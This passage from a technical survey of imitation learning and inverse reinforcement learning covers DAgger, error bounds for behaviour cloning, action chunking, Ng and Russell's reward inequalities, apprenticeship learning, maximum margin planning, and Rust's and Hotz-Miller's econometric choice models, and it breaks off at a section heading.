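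Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space. A human supplied the correct steering, and the learner was a linear function of a shrunken screen image. The ordinary clone did not improve with more laps. Bagnell reports that it failed three or four times per lap, while DAgger's failures quickly dropped to nearly none with the same number of labelled examples. After 15 rounds, each adding one lap of about 1,000 examples, the DAgger policy never fell off the track.

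In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that could simulate the game exactly. The ordinary clone often got stuck against obstacles. The planner always jumped well before reaching them, so its records contained no examples of getting free. Once learners reached those positions and the planner labelled them, later policies learned to escape, and the average distance rose to about 3,000 on stages roughly 4,200 to 4,300 long. The gain was smaller in handwriting recognition, where each prediction affects only a small part of the next input. Character accuracy rose from 83.6 to 85.5 per cent.

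The method has practical drawbacks, since an expert must be available during training and must judge the right action without feeling its effect. It also doesn't supply information that the policy's inputs lack. Bagnell reports that a DAgger-trained drone flew through dense forest nearly as well as a human pilot. In many of its remaining crashes, the drone dodged a tree, lost sight of it and then hit it sideways while avoiding another.

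### When cloning avoids the quadratic penalty

The T²ε bound treats ε as given. In practice, a designer has a number of demonstrations and wants to know how much worse than the expert a clone trained on them will perform. Foster, Block and Misra studied this question in 2024 for cloning with log loss, a training penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the clone assigns to the expert's action. They found that the number of demonstrations needed for a given accuracy need not grow with T.

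A simple case shows why. Suppose the expert is deterministic and is one of N candidate policies, and the learner picks a candidate that agrees with every action in n demonstrations. A candidate that would depart from the expert somewhere in more than a fraction δ of runs has a chance of at most (1 − δ)ⁿ of passing this check. Allowing for all N candidates and a 5 per cent chance of bad luck gives

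δ = ln(N/0.05) / n.

With 1,000 candidates and 1,000 demonstrations, δ is about 1 per cent. The formula does not depend on T, the length of the run, because each demonstration tests a candidate over the entire run. If the total cost of a run lies between 0 and 1, the expected loss is at most about 0.01 whatever T is, but if each step can have a cost of up to 1, the expected loss is at most about 0.01 × T.

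This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's result. If a clone departs from the expert in only 1 per cent of runs, its per-step error ε can be as low as 0.01/T, and T²ε is then also 0.01 × T. Their penalty is quadratic in T when ε stays fixed as the task gets longer.

*Learning When to Stop* (2026) gives the two main conditions for the 2024 result: the cumulative cost must be controlled, and the policies must share parameters across time steps. Without sharing, the number of candidates, N, may grow with the task. If the policy is a separate table of actions for each time step, the logarithm of N grows in proportion to T, and with costs of up to 1 per step, the quadratic penalty returns. The paper also cites a 2020 result that cloning's quadratic dependence is unavoidable in the worst case for such tabular problems, even if the learner can actively query the expert. When the conditions of the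 2024 result hold, cloning matches the best worst-case rate available to interactive methods, so DAgger's extra labels cannot improve that rate.

The argument also holds only if some candidate matches the expert. If a human driver uses a memory of the last ten seconds that the clone lacks, no candidate passes the check in the long run. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) studies this case, where it again becomes useful to let the learner run its own policy during training. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) describes one algorithm that does this, GUITAR, which can start the learner's practice runs from states the expert visited. GUITAR requires access to the environment as well as records.

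Noise in the records can be more damaging. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) proves that, for some problems with a corrupted expert, any method that uses only recorded demonstrations needs a number of demonstrations at least proportional to 1/(1 − η)^(T+1), where η is the level of corruption. At η = 0.1, lengthening the task by 50 steps multiplies this factor by about 190. The proof concerns very accurate imitation, where the target error shrinks exponentially as the task lengthens, so it does not imply that rougher imitation of a noisy expert always needs so many demonstrations.

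### Why continuous actions are harder

Exact agreement with the expert is a reasonable test when actions are button presses or words, but not when they are continuous, like steering angles. A clone that turns the wheel by 3.001 degrees when the expert turns it by 3 counts as disagreeing. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a simple example. From n exact samples of a function with bounded slope on the interval from 0 to 1, a learner can reach an error of about 1/n and still have zero probability of predicting a new value exactly. The clone then departs from the expert in every run, so bounds that count disagreements allow the maximum loss even though the errors are small.

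The clone's performance depends instead on whether small errors die out. The scalar expert with gain 3 at a = 1 produces dx/dt = −2x. If a clone adds a constant error of 0.1 to every action, the plant obeys dx/dt = −2x + 0.1 and the deviation settles at 0.05. Simchowitz and colleagues prove more generally that when the clone's policy is smooth and keeps the true plant stable in a strong sense, the loss is at most the training error times a constant that does not depend on T.

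A learner that doesn't know the dynamics cannot be sure of meeting this condition. Consider two discrete-time plants on which the same input has opposite effects:

x′ = 0.5x + u, with an expert using u = −x;
x′ = 0.5x − u, with an expert using u = x.

Each plant is stable without control, and remains stable under its own expert, which makes it obey x′ = −0.5x. If each expert controls the other's plant, both plants obey x′ = 1.5x, and any error grows by half at every step. Applying no control would keep either plant stable but would imitate either expert poorly.

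A learner could soon tell these scalar plants apart from their records. The plants in Simchowitz and colleagues' proof have more state variables, and the expert's runs stay at zero in one direction, so the learner cannot tell from the records how the plant responds there. The proof shows that the learner cannot both fit the expert's actions and guarantee stability on every plant that might have produced the records. For some stable plants with smooth, deterministic experts, the loss over T steps of any learner that returns a similarly simple policy grows at least in proportion to 1.05^T times the achievable training error, until it reaches a ceiling. The factor 1.05^T is about 130 at 100 steps and 17,000 at 200.

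This result also applies to inverse reinforcement learning that uses the same records and has no further access to the plant. It does not apply to a learner that knows the dynamics, as in most inverse optimal control, because that learner can limit its search to policies that stabilise the true plant.

Simchowitz and colleagues also tested several learning methods on a plant built to be difficult in this way. Ordinary cloning with a squared-error loss accumulated large errors. Applying no input or random inputs gave larger errors at first, but these did not accumulate, and both eventually beat every learned policy. Among the learned policies, a diffusion policy, which generates an action by refining random noise, did better than ordinary cloning. It improved further with action chunking, in which the robot carries out a sequence of predicted actions before observing the state again.

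The theorem does not apply to these methods because their policies are not simple by its definition. Another remedy is to vary the demonstrations. If the expert stabilises the plant and its runs are spread widely enough over the nearby states, errors compound only to a limited extent under ordinary cloning, even if the plant is unstable without the expert. If the plant may be unstable and the runs are not spread in this way, every method that relies only on recorded demonstrations has error that grows exponentially in the worst case.

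Two papers from 2026 examine why chunking works. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that, for smooth deterministic dynamics, chunks of k actions limit error growth over T steps to the order of (k + 1)^(T/k) if the policy fits the demonstrator well over the whole chunk. For 40 steps, this expression is about a trillion with single actions and 59,049 with chunks of eight. The same bound holds for a delayed policy, which predicts each action from an earlier state. That policy still makes a new decision at every step, so making fewer decisions cannot fully explain why chunking works.

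Stability could also explain why chunking works, because a stable plant would damp errors made during a chunk. In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) tested this on twelve robot manipulation tasks by adding a small error to an action and measuring whether its effect grew or shrank. Few states clearly damped the error. Growth was common among states with conclusive measurements, and letting the policy replan after the error seldom turned growth into damping. Reliable damping by the plant therefore cannot explain chunking's success on these tasks.

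The bounds differ because they give the learner different things:

| What the learner has | Other conditions | Worst-case effect of a longer task |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed error rate ε on the expert's states | Costs of 0 to 1 per step | Loss grows as T²ε |
| Expert labels on its own states | A mistake costs the expert at most u to repair | Loss grows as uTε |
| A fixed number of clean demonstrations | Expert among the candidates, shared parameters, bounded total cost | No growth in loss |
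| Demonstrations with continuous actions | Unknown but stable plant, simple learned policy | Loss grows exponentially, up to a ceiling |
| Corrupted demonstrations | Very high accuracy required | Number of demonstrations grows exponentially |

### What the expert would do on another plant

All these guarantees concern the plant the expert was working on. Researchers who cloned human operators soon wanted more. Bratko (1997) argued for describing an operator's strategy in terms of goals, subgoals and the reasons for actions, partly so that less skilled operators could learn it. In *Goal-Directed Learning to Fly*, Isaac and Sammut learned a pilot's goal settings separately from the control skill that achieves them, and reused the learned manoeuvres on a flight path that also included new manoeuvres. Their system went some way towards recovering an objective, but it still learned the control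 skill from the pilot's behaviour.

A clone that has no recovered objective cannot work out a new response when the dynamics change. *Learning When to Stop* handles arbitrary changes in dynamics by letting the learner imitate selectively and stop. This can prevent a bad action, but it does not predict what the expert would do.

On the scalar plant, two experts with different costs can both use a gain of 3 at a = 1 and still choose different gains at a = 4, so more demonstrations at a = 1 would not distinguish them. DAgger could learn either expert's gain at a = 4 by collecting labels there, but only if the expert already knows how to control the new plant and is available to provide labels.

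## 1998 to 2007: inverse reinforcement learning and apprenticeship learning

In *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, Russell (1998) posed the problem of estimating the reward function behind an expert's actions. Kalman had asked much the same question about linear controllers in 1964, but Russell was thinking of people, animals and learning machines.

According to LessWrong's introduction to the subject, one of Russell's motives was scientific. Nobody can observe the reward function of a person or an animal directly, so a scientist has to infer it from behaviour. Another motive was to let a machine apprentice learn the demonstrator's reward as a step towards doing the task itself. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) illustrate the scientific use with foraging bees and singing birds. A biologist might want to know how much further a bee will fly for more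 nectar.

Earlier researchers had usually explained behaviour by proposing a simple objective and checking whether it reproduced the behaviour. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) cites Hogan's 1984 proposal that primates move their limbs to minimise jerk, the rate of change of acceleration, and mentions related examples in economics. Inverse reinforcement learning instead computes the objective from the behaviour.

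According to lecture slides from Brown University (2024), inferring a reward from demonstrations may make sense in robotics, where a reward is often just a means of getting a certain behaviour, but less clearly in finance, where costs and rewards already correspond to real things.

### Which rewards make a policy optimal?

Two years after Russell's paper, Ng and Russell characterised every reward function for which a given policy is optimal, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Suppose that the reward depends only on the state, so that R is a column of numbers, one for each state. Let P hold the transition probabilities under the expert's policy, and let Pᵤ hold the probabilities if the expert took action u in every state instead. The value of a state under the expert's policy is its own reward plus the discounted value of the next state:

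V = R + γPV, so V = (I − γP)⁻¹R.

The policy is optimal exactly when no change of action in any state would improve on it. As Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, shows, the reward for the present state drops out of this comparison because it is the same whatever the expert does there. Only the average value of the next state matters, so the condition is PV ≥ PᵤV. Substituting for V gives

(P − Pᵤ)(I − γP)⁻¹R ≥ 0, for every action u and in every state.

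The analyst knows the dynamics and the policy, so R is the only unknown, and the inequalities are linear in R. Any constant reward, including zero, satisfies them all, because it gives the expert no reason to prefer one action to another.

Even the rewards that do vary can differ a great deal. Take three rooms in a row with rewards r₁, r₂ and r₃, and let γ be 0.9. The expert can go left or right, and walking into an end wall leaves it where it is. It always goes right, so it ends up in room 3 and stays there. The three inequalities are

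room 1: −r₁ + 0.1r₂ + 0.9r₃ ≥ 0
room 2: −r₁ − 0.9r₂ + 1.9r₃ ≥ 0
room 3: r₃ − r₂ ≥ 0.

If r₁ is 0 and r₃ is 1, then r₂ can be anything from −9 to 1. The expert would walk through the middle room whether it liked that room as much as the last one or found it so unpleasant that crossing it was barely worthwhile.

To pick one answer, Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward that most clearly separates the expert's policy from worse ones. In this example, that means making the sum of the three left-hand sides, −2r₁ − 1.8r₂ + 3.8r₃, as large as possible. Each reward needs a cap, say between −1 and 1, or the analyst could increase the sum for ever by scaling everything up. Ng and Russell also subtracted a penalty λ times the total size of the rewards, which, as The Gradient explains, favours reward functions that are non-zero in only a few states. The result is a linear program, a type of problem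 that standard software solves efficiently. Here are its solutions for the three rooms:

| Penalty λ | r₁ | r₂ | r₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.8 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Between 1.8 and 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Between 2 and 3.8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Above 3.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The expert's policy is optimal under all four. The analyst's choice of λ, not the expert's behaviour, determines whether room 1 comes out as unpleasant or neutral. A preference for simple rewards is a guess about what an animal wants, though it may be a sensible one.

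Ng and Russell gave two further algorithms. One handles infinitely many states by representing the reward as a weighted sum of chosen functions of the state. The other uses a finite set of recorded trajectories when the full policy is unavailable.

### The same inverse problem as Kalman's

In both Kalman's problem and Ng and Russell's, the analyst knows the dynamics and the whole policy, computes the long-run value of following it, and checks that no other action does better. The answers look different because a linear controller can vary its action continuously. At the best action, a tiny change in either direction makes almost no difference to the total cost, which gives an equation. In the scalar example, this equation fixed q/r at exactly 3. An expert with two actions only has to prefer one to the other, which gives an inequality and leaves a range of answers. Kalman also excluded the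 zero cost from the start by requiring a positive weight on effort.

Some policies fail Ng and Russell's test, much as some controllers fail Kalman's. One example is the policy of an animal that moves back and forth between two rooms at every step. Each move is optimal only if the room the animal enters is worth at least as much as the one it leaves, so the two rooms must have equal values. Their rewards must then be equal too, so no reward that distinguishes the rooms can explain the policy. If the reward can also depend on the action, every policy passes, as every linear control law did once Kreindler and Jameson allowed products of state and action in the cost.

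### Matching the expert's totals

Abbeel and Ng wanted a machine that could do the task, so they did not need to determine which reward was correct. Their main example was motorway driving. They said that they could both drive but could not confidently write down how a good driver weighs speed against following distance, lane changes and other factors. An earlier method by Atkeson and Schaal, which penalised a robot arm for straying from a demonstrated path, would not work on a motorway because the traffic is different every time.

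They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, R(x) = w·φ(x), with unknown weights w. A feature might be 1 when the car is in the right-hand lane and 0 otherwise. The value of a policy is then

E[ Σₜ γᵗ w·φ(xₜ) ] = w·μ(π), where μ(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ φ(xₜ) ].

The vector μ(π) contains the policy's feature expectations, the discounted total of each feature that it collects on average. Suppose the learner finds a policy whose feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the expert's, μ_E. If the sizes of the weights add up to at most 1, then

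|w·μ(π) − w·μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε.

The learner therefore earns nearly the same reward as the expert whatever the weights are. The apprentice in the scalar example relied on this when it matched the expert's squared deviation and squared effort. If each state-action pair has its own feature, the feature expectations become the occupancy measure, and the result holds for every possible reward function.

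Abbeel and Ng gave two algorithms for finding such a policy. The simpler one, the projection method, keeps a running point μ̄ that represents a mixture of the policies found so far:

1. Start with any policy and set μ̄ to its feature expectations.
2. Take w = μ_E − μ̄ as a guess at the weights. This rewards features that the mixture collects too little of and penalises those it collects too much of. Stop if w is shorter than ε.
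3. Compute the optimal policy for the reward w·φ, and then its feature expectations.
4. Draw a line from μ̄ to the new policy's feature expectations, move μ̄ to the point on it nearest to μ_E, and return to step 2.

In the second step, the other algorithm instead finds the weights under which the expert outperforms every earlier policy by the largest margin. A support vector machine uses the same calculation to separate two groups of points.

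Both algorithms return a collection of policies, at least one of which must come within ε of the expert's performance under the true reward. The designer can inspect the policies and choose one, or the learner can mix them by picking one at random at the start of each run and following it to the end.

For example, suppose a cleaning robot can work in the kitchen or the study at every step, and each room has its own feature. The expert spends 60 per cent of its discounted time in the kitchen and 40 per cent in the study. The learner starts with a policy that never leaves the kitchen, so its shares are (1, 0) against the expert's (0.6, 0.4). Its first guess at the reward weights is (−0.4, 0.4), and the best policy for that reward is to stay in the study, with shares (0, 1). The expert's shares lie exactly on the line between those of the two policies, so the learner mixes the policies 60 to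 40 and stops.

The mixture earns as much as the expert under any weights on the two rooms. Yet the only reward the learner used along the way penalised the kitchen, where the expert spent most of its time, and its final guess at the reward was zero. If the expert was optimal, it must have valued the two rooms equally, because otherwise it could have earned more by staying in the better one. Abbeel and Ng note that their guarantees depend on matching the feature expectations and that the algorithm may not recover the right reward.

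The guarantee covers averages over many runs. The robot spends each run entirely in one room, whereas the expert may have divided every run between the two rooms. The robot's behavior would not satisfy an owner who wants both rooms clean every day, but no weighted sum of the two features can express that preference. *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* later showed how to convert any such mixture of policies into a single stationary policy with the same expected reward, but the guarantee still covers only rewards that the chosen features can express.

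### How many demonstrations does it take?

Abbeel and Ng proved that both algorithms stop after a number of rounds at most of the order of

k/((1 − γ)²ε²) · log( k/((1 − γ)ε) ),

where k is the number of features. For the learner to come within ε of the expert with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

m ≥ 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ)

demonstrations. Neither formula includes the number of states. With 64 features, an allowed error of 10 per cent of the largest possible total and 95 per cent confidence, the second formula asks for about 100,000 demonstrations. If the true reward is not quite a weighted sum of the features, performance declines in proportion to the largest error.

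In practice the learner needed far fewer demonstrations. In the first experiment, Abbeel and Ng divided a grid of 128 by 128 cells into 64 square blocks with one feature each. About a tenth of the blocks had a positive reward, and each move had a 30 per cent chance of failing and sending the agent in a random direction. A few demonstrations brought the learner close to the expert's performance, and it needed fewer still when Abbeel and Ng specified which blocks had rewards.

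They compared it with three simple forms of copying. The first repeated the expert's action in any cell where it had seen the expert and moved at random elsewhere. It needed many more demonstrations than their method. The other two used a single rule for each block, either the expert's most common action or a random choice in the expert's proportions. These two did better at first but never matched the expert, because one rule per block is too crude.

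The comparison favored the apprentice. Its planner had the exact transition probabilities, and the features matched the blocks on which the true reward depended. The copying methods had no planner. The experiment therefore supports using a reward when the learner already knows the dynamics and the right features, but it is weaker evidence for other cases.

The second experiment used a driving simulator. The car travelled at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than the other traffic, and could steer into any of three lanes or drive along either verge. One of the authors demonstrated each of five driving styles for two minutes, which gave 1,200 samples per style. Five of the 15 features described the car's position across the road, and the other ten described the distance to the nearest car in its lane. The algorithm ran for 30 rounds, and a person then chose a policy by inspection.

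Abbeel and Ng report that the chosen policy reproduced the driving style in every case. The "nice" driver avoided collisions and preferred the right-hand lane, where it spent 59.8 per cent of its discounted time. The learner spent 60.4 per cent there and almost never hit anything. The "nasty" driver tried to hit other cars and had a collision figure of 0.117, compared with 0.133 for the learner. Some figures matched less closely, such as time in the middle lane, which was 46.7 per cent for the nasty driver and 32.0 per cent for the learner.

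These policies could not be scored against a true reward, since the drivers were following a style rather than a formula. Many of the weights still make sense. For the nice driver, they are negative for collisions and highest for the right-hand lane. Others look arbitrary, such as those for a driver who stayed in the middle lane throughout and ignored all other traffic. The algorithm gave the right-hand lane a weight of −0.51 and the left-hand lane −0.28, but nothing in those two minutes of driving suggests that the driver disliked the right-hand lane more than the left-hand lane.

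### One cost function for many maps

A mixture of policies for a single environment is of little use to a robot that must cross unfamiliar ground. Such robots often have a planner that finds the lowest-cost path across a map, and engineers have to set the cost of each kind of terrain. In *Maximum Margin Planning*, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) learned those costs from example paths on several maps, so that the planner could use them on new maps.

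Their method looks for weights that make each demonstrated path cheaper than every alternative, and by a wider margin when the alternative is more different from the demonstration. A simple measure of the difference is the number of cells on the alternative that the teacher's path avoids. Suppose the teacher follows a road for 10 cells when a shortcut would cross 6 cells of grass. If a road cell costs r and a grass cell costs g, the requirement is

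6g ≥ 10r + 6.

With r = 0.6, the planner would choose the road whenever g was above 1, but the margin requires g to be at least 2. The margin also rules out the zero-cost solution, because the two paths would then cost the same, and the road has to cost at least 6 less.

There are too many paths to check one by one, so the algorithm uses the planner to find the one that most needs correcting. It temporarily lowers the cost of cells the teacher avoided, then plans the best path. If that path differs from the demonstration, the algorithm raises the cost of features that appear more in the planned path than in the demonstration and lowers the cost of those that appear less. It repeats this for every map, while a further term keeps the weights small. Each round needs only an ordinary planning run, so the method can use fast specialised planners such as A*, which searches for the lowest-cost route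 through a map.

In one test, Ratliff and colleagues used satellite images and two example paths, one that followed a road and one that kept to the trees. On a different part of the map, the planner followed roads or stayed under cover, depending on which example it had learned from. In a second test, which used laser data from a helicopter survey, the learned paths often matched the teacher's closely. Where they did not, they still avoided buildings and grass in favour of roads.

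For comparison, Ratliff and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the teacher's next move from the local terrain and the direction and distance of the goal. It was typically right 70 to 85 per cent of the time, but the complete paths it produced were poor. They also had an expert label regions by hand as low, medium or high cost. The resulting cost maps looked right, but the planner's paths were much worse than with the learned costs. A cost function can match a person's impression of the terrain and still have the wrong ratios between the costs of different kinds of terrain.

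Ratliff and colleagues describe their aim as mimicking the teacher's output, without assuming that there is a true reward behind it. They considered matching feature expectations a demanding target, since a learner that achieves it is as good as the expert under every weighting of the features. Their own target is a problem when the teacher is inconsistent. If someone takes two different routes between the same points on the same map, no cost function can give each route a lower cost than the other. The method lets a demonstration miss its margin for a penalty, which yields a compromise but doesn't explain why the teacher varied. Probability models of imperfect experts deal with this inconsistency directly.

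### Doing better than the expert

A learner that matches the expert's feature expectations also matches the expert's faults. In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), Syed and Schapire avoided this problem for cases where the designer knows which features are good and which are bad, but not how much each matters. They reversed the bad features so that a higher value of any feature is better. The true weights are then nonnegative and add up to 1.

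The learner plays a game against an imaginary opponent who chooses the weights. It looks for the mixture of policies that gives

maximum over policies π: the minimum, over permitted weights w, of w·μ(π) − w·μ_E.

This resembles the worst-case definition of apprenticeship learning in terms of costs, but with a narrower set of objectives. The best result v* is never negative, because a theorem of von Neumann shows that v* is the same if the opponent chooses first, and the optimal policy for any fixed weights does at least as well as the expert under those weights.

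Sometimes v* is positive. Suppose the expert scores 0.5 on one feature and 0.2 on another, and the learner has two policies to choose from. Policy A scores 0.6 and 0.4, and policy B scores 0.9 and 0.1. Policy A beats the expert by at least 0.1 under any permitted weights, while policy B loses to the expert if only the second feature matters. Using A five times out of six and B once averages 0.65 and 0.35, which is 0.15 better than the expert on both features and therefore under any permitted weights.

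With thousands of features and an enormous number of policies, the learner needs a faster method. Syed and Schapire's algorithm starts with equal weights and computes the optimal policy for them. It then reduces each weight by a factor that depends on how well that policy did on the feature compared with the expert, so the next policy concentrates on the features where the learner is behind. After enough rounds, an equal mixture of all the policies is close to the best one. The bound on the number of rounds grows with log k, while Abbeel and Ng's grows at least with k. Going from 10 features to 1,000 triples the new bound and multiplies the old one by more than a hundred.

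Syed and Schapire tested both methods in a driving simulator of their own with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road:

| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road events per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert, indifferent to collisions | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Projection method, after the fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Game method, after the fast expert | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
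| Bad expert, who tries to crash and leave the road | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Projection method, after the bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Game method, after the bad expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| Game method, with no expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |

The projection method copied both experts exactly on these measures. The game method did better than both under a reward whose signs the designer supplied, but the improvement came from the designer's knowledge that collisions are bad. After watching the bad expert, the learner had the same results as a learner with no expert to watch. If the bad driver really did enjoy crashing, the learner did worse by that driver's own objective.

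A designer who is unsure whether a feature raises or lowers the reward can include both the feature and its negative. This forces v* to zero, and the learner goes back to copying the expert. Syed and Schapire also sketch a version for unknown dynamics, which estimates the transitions from the expert's records. It treats every rarely visited state-action pair as if it led to a dead end, so the learner stays where the expert has been.

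### Helicopters

The best-known physical demonstration from these years used a remote-controlled helicopter. *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight* (Abbeel, Coates and colleagues, 2006) reports the first autonomous completion of four aerobatic manoeuvres on a real helicopter: a low-speed forward flip, a low-speed sideways roll, a funnel with the tail pointing inwards and a funnel with the nose pointing inwards.

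According to Abbeel and colleagues, a human pilot's flights helped them find a model of the helicopter's dynamics and a reward function. Arora and Doshi describe the reward as an expert's preferences over 24 features, which Abbeel's team learned from recorded flights by inverse reinforcement learning. The team then used ordinary optimal control to turn the model and the reward into a controller, applying differential dynamic programming, an extension of the linear-quadratic regulator.

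A flip can fail because the model or the reward is wrong, or because the controller is poor. The successful flights show that all three were good enough together. Several different sets of reward weights might have produced an acceptable flip, so the flights do not show that the weights were the pilot's own.

In later work the demonstrations supplied a target trajectory for the helicopter to follow. Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010) describe an extension that let their helicopters fly "chaos", which many consider the hardest aerobatic manoeuvre. The expert had demonstrated only in-place flips, not chaos itself.

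### Asking for the most useful demonstrations

The methods above learn from whatever demonstrations the expert provides. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) lets the learner choose the state from which the expert starts each demonstration. This is useful when an expert's time is expensive, or when dangerous situations are too rare to appear in ordinary records.

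The learner begins with a range of possible reward functions and a probability for each, and updates the probabilities after every demonstration. It assumes that the expert can make mistakes but is less likely to choose worse actions than better ones. The learner seeks a policy that is "probably approximately correct", which means that with probability at least 1 − δ its total reward is within ε of the best possible. This guarantee is relative to the optimal policy rather than to the expert, as Abbeel and Ng's was, and an apprentice that learns enough can outperform an expert who sometimes makes mistakes.

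To choose a starting state, the learner considers its current policy and asks, for every state and every alternative action, whether the alternative would be better by ε(1 − γ) or more. It requests the demonstration that it expects to tell it most about the answers. The threshold comes from adding up small losses. A policy that loses less than ε(1 − γ) at every step loses less than

ε(1 − γ)(1 + γ + γ² + …) = ε

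in total.

This aim differs from learning the reward itself. Once the learner knows that one action is better than another in some state, it does not need to know by how much, although a scientist studying the expert's preferences might want to. Bajgar and colleagues give a separate rule for choosing demonstrations when the main goal is to learn the reward.

They also show how a plausible rule can fail. An earlier method requested demonstrations where the expert's actions were hardest to predict. One of their grid worlds has a "jail" that the agent can never leave, so every action there is equally good and the expert acts at random. More demonstrations don't make these actions any easier to predict, so the earlier method can keep requesting them forever without learning anything. The new rule avoids this problem because no action in the jail would improve the policy.

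Bajgar and colleagues prove bounds on the expected number of demonstrations their method needs, and describe this as the first such guarantee for active learning from imperfect experts. The learner has to know the dynamics and how error-prone the expert is, and the method so far covers only finite sets of states and actions.

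## From 1987 in economics and 2008 in machine learning: probability models of imperfect experts

Ng and Russell's inequalities assume that the expert never makes a mistake. Real experts do make mistakes, and a single odd action can rule out every sensible objective. Suppose the expert in the three-room example, who otherwise always walks right, once steps left from the middle room. If both moves are optimal there, the inequality for room 2 becomes an equality, and the other two inequalities then force r₁ = r₂ = r₃, which gives the expert no reason to prefer any room.

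Economists dealt with this problem by treating each choice as random, with probabilities that depend on the objective. Machine-learning researchers reached the same formula two decades later from a different starting point.

### Costs that the analyst cannot see

In *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, Rust (1987) studied a single expert, Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the city buses of Madison, Wisconsin. Each month Zurcher decided whether to replace each bus's engine. Rust used about ten years of mileage and repair records to look for the costs that would make Zurcher's decisions optimal. A footnote calls this the "inverse" of the usual problem in operations research, which is to derive a replacement policy from the costs.

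If mileage were the only factor, the optimal policy would be to replace every engine at the same mileage. Zurcher replaced engines at anywhere from 82,400 to 387,300 miles, so no single threshold fits his decisions. Rust could have added a random error to the threshold rule, but that would have meant assuming both that Zurcher optimises and that he departs from the optimum at random.

Rust assumed instead that Zurcher knew things that were missing from the records. A driver might have reported that an old bus was running smoothly, or the workshop might have had no free bay. In the model, each option's payoff includes a random shock ε, which Zurcher sees before choosing but the analyst never sees. The analyst can therefore calculate only the probability of each choice, even though Zurcher always makes the best one.

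Let Q(x, u) be the value of option u at mileage x, including its future consequences but not this month's shock. Zurcher replaces the engine when

Q(x, replace) + ε_replace > Q(x, keep) + ε_keep.

Rust gave the shocks an extreme-value distribution, which is a lopsided bell curve, and assumed that they were independent from month to month once mileage was taken into account. The difference between two such shocks follows a logistic curve, so

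P(replace | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(Q(x, keep) − Q(x, replace))).

If the two options have equal value, Zurcher replaces half the time. If keeping is better by 3, Zurcher still replaces in about 5 per cent of months. With more options, the probability of each is proportional to the exponential of its value. Policies of this form are soft-optimal. The expected value of the best option, before the shocks are known, also has a simple formula, and the full model is

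Q(x, u) = R(x, u) + γ E[V(x′)]
V(x) = log Σᵤ exp Q(x, u)
π(u | x) = exp(Q(x, u) − V(x)).

Ordinary dynamic programming would use the largest Q(x, u) for V(x) instead of the logarithm of the sum.

Rust's estimation method, the nested fixed point algorithm, has two loops. For each trial set of costs, the inner loop solves these equations for 90 bands of mileage. The outer loop adjusts the costs to make Zurcher's actual decisions as probable as possible. Each trial took about four minutes on an IBM PC.

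Rust could not infer the scale of the costs from Zurcher's choices, because doubling every cost and every shock would not change any decision. Rust therefore fixed the variance of the shocks at a standard value and used Zurcher's own figures to convert the results to dollars. Replacing an engine in a newer bus cost $9,499 on average. On that scale, every 5,000 miles added $3.75 to a newer bus's monthly running cost, compared with $1.70 for a bus from 1975. This difference would explain why Zurcher replaced the newer buses' engines about 57,600 miles sooner even though each replacement cost 25 per cent more. On the same scale, each shock has a standard deviation of about $1,040, so unseen causes account for a good deal of Zurcher's behaviour in the model.

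Some of the results depended heavily on Rust's assumptions. Few buses had run beyond 300,000 miles, and a statistical test could not reject any of the cost curves Rust tried, although they implied very different replacement rates at high mileage. Rust asked Zurcher to choose among them, and he picked the ones in which the replacement rate levels off at 7 or 8 per cent a month. Another test rejected the assumption of independent shocks for the newer buses, but not for those from 1975.

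Rust estimated the costs so that he could predict how many engines Zurcher would buy at other prices. A regression of past purchases on price would have been useless because engine prices had hardly changed. Rust could instead change the replacement cost in the model and solve it again, much as the scalar learner re-optimised when the plant changed.

### Starting from the choice frequencies

Solving the dynamic program again for every trial set of costs is slow. Hotz and Miller (1993), in *Conditional Choice Probabilities and the Estimation of Dynamic Models*, avoided this by estimating the choice probabilities first. Suppose that managers replace 5 per cent of engines each month at a certain mileage. The soft-optimal formula then gives

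Q(x, replace) − Q(x, keep) = log(0.05/0.95) = −2.94.

An analyst can therefore calculate the difference in value from a count of choices. Hotz and Miller proved that choice probabilities determine these differences for other shock distributions too.

The future part of each value also becomes easier to calculate. The analyst uses the frequencies of the choices people made in each situation, rather than working out what the expert would do later under each trial reward. The future value is then an average of rewards over those choices, with a correction for the favourable shocks that led people to make them. Only the reward remains unknown, and the second stage estimates it without dynamic programming.

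Hotz and Miller applied the method to married couples in the 1975 National Fertility Survey, who could use no contraception, a temporary method or sterilisation. The model treats sterilisation as permanent, so couples who choose it make no later contraceptive choices, and its value is easy to write down. Hotz and Miller could then compare the values of the other options with it using only the next period's choice frequencies.

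The shortcut requires data from every situation an expert might reach, and the analyst must observe every lasting influence on the choices. Rust's approach calculates the later choices from the model, so in principle it can work with records of only the first few periods.

### Maximum entropy over routes

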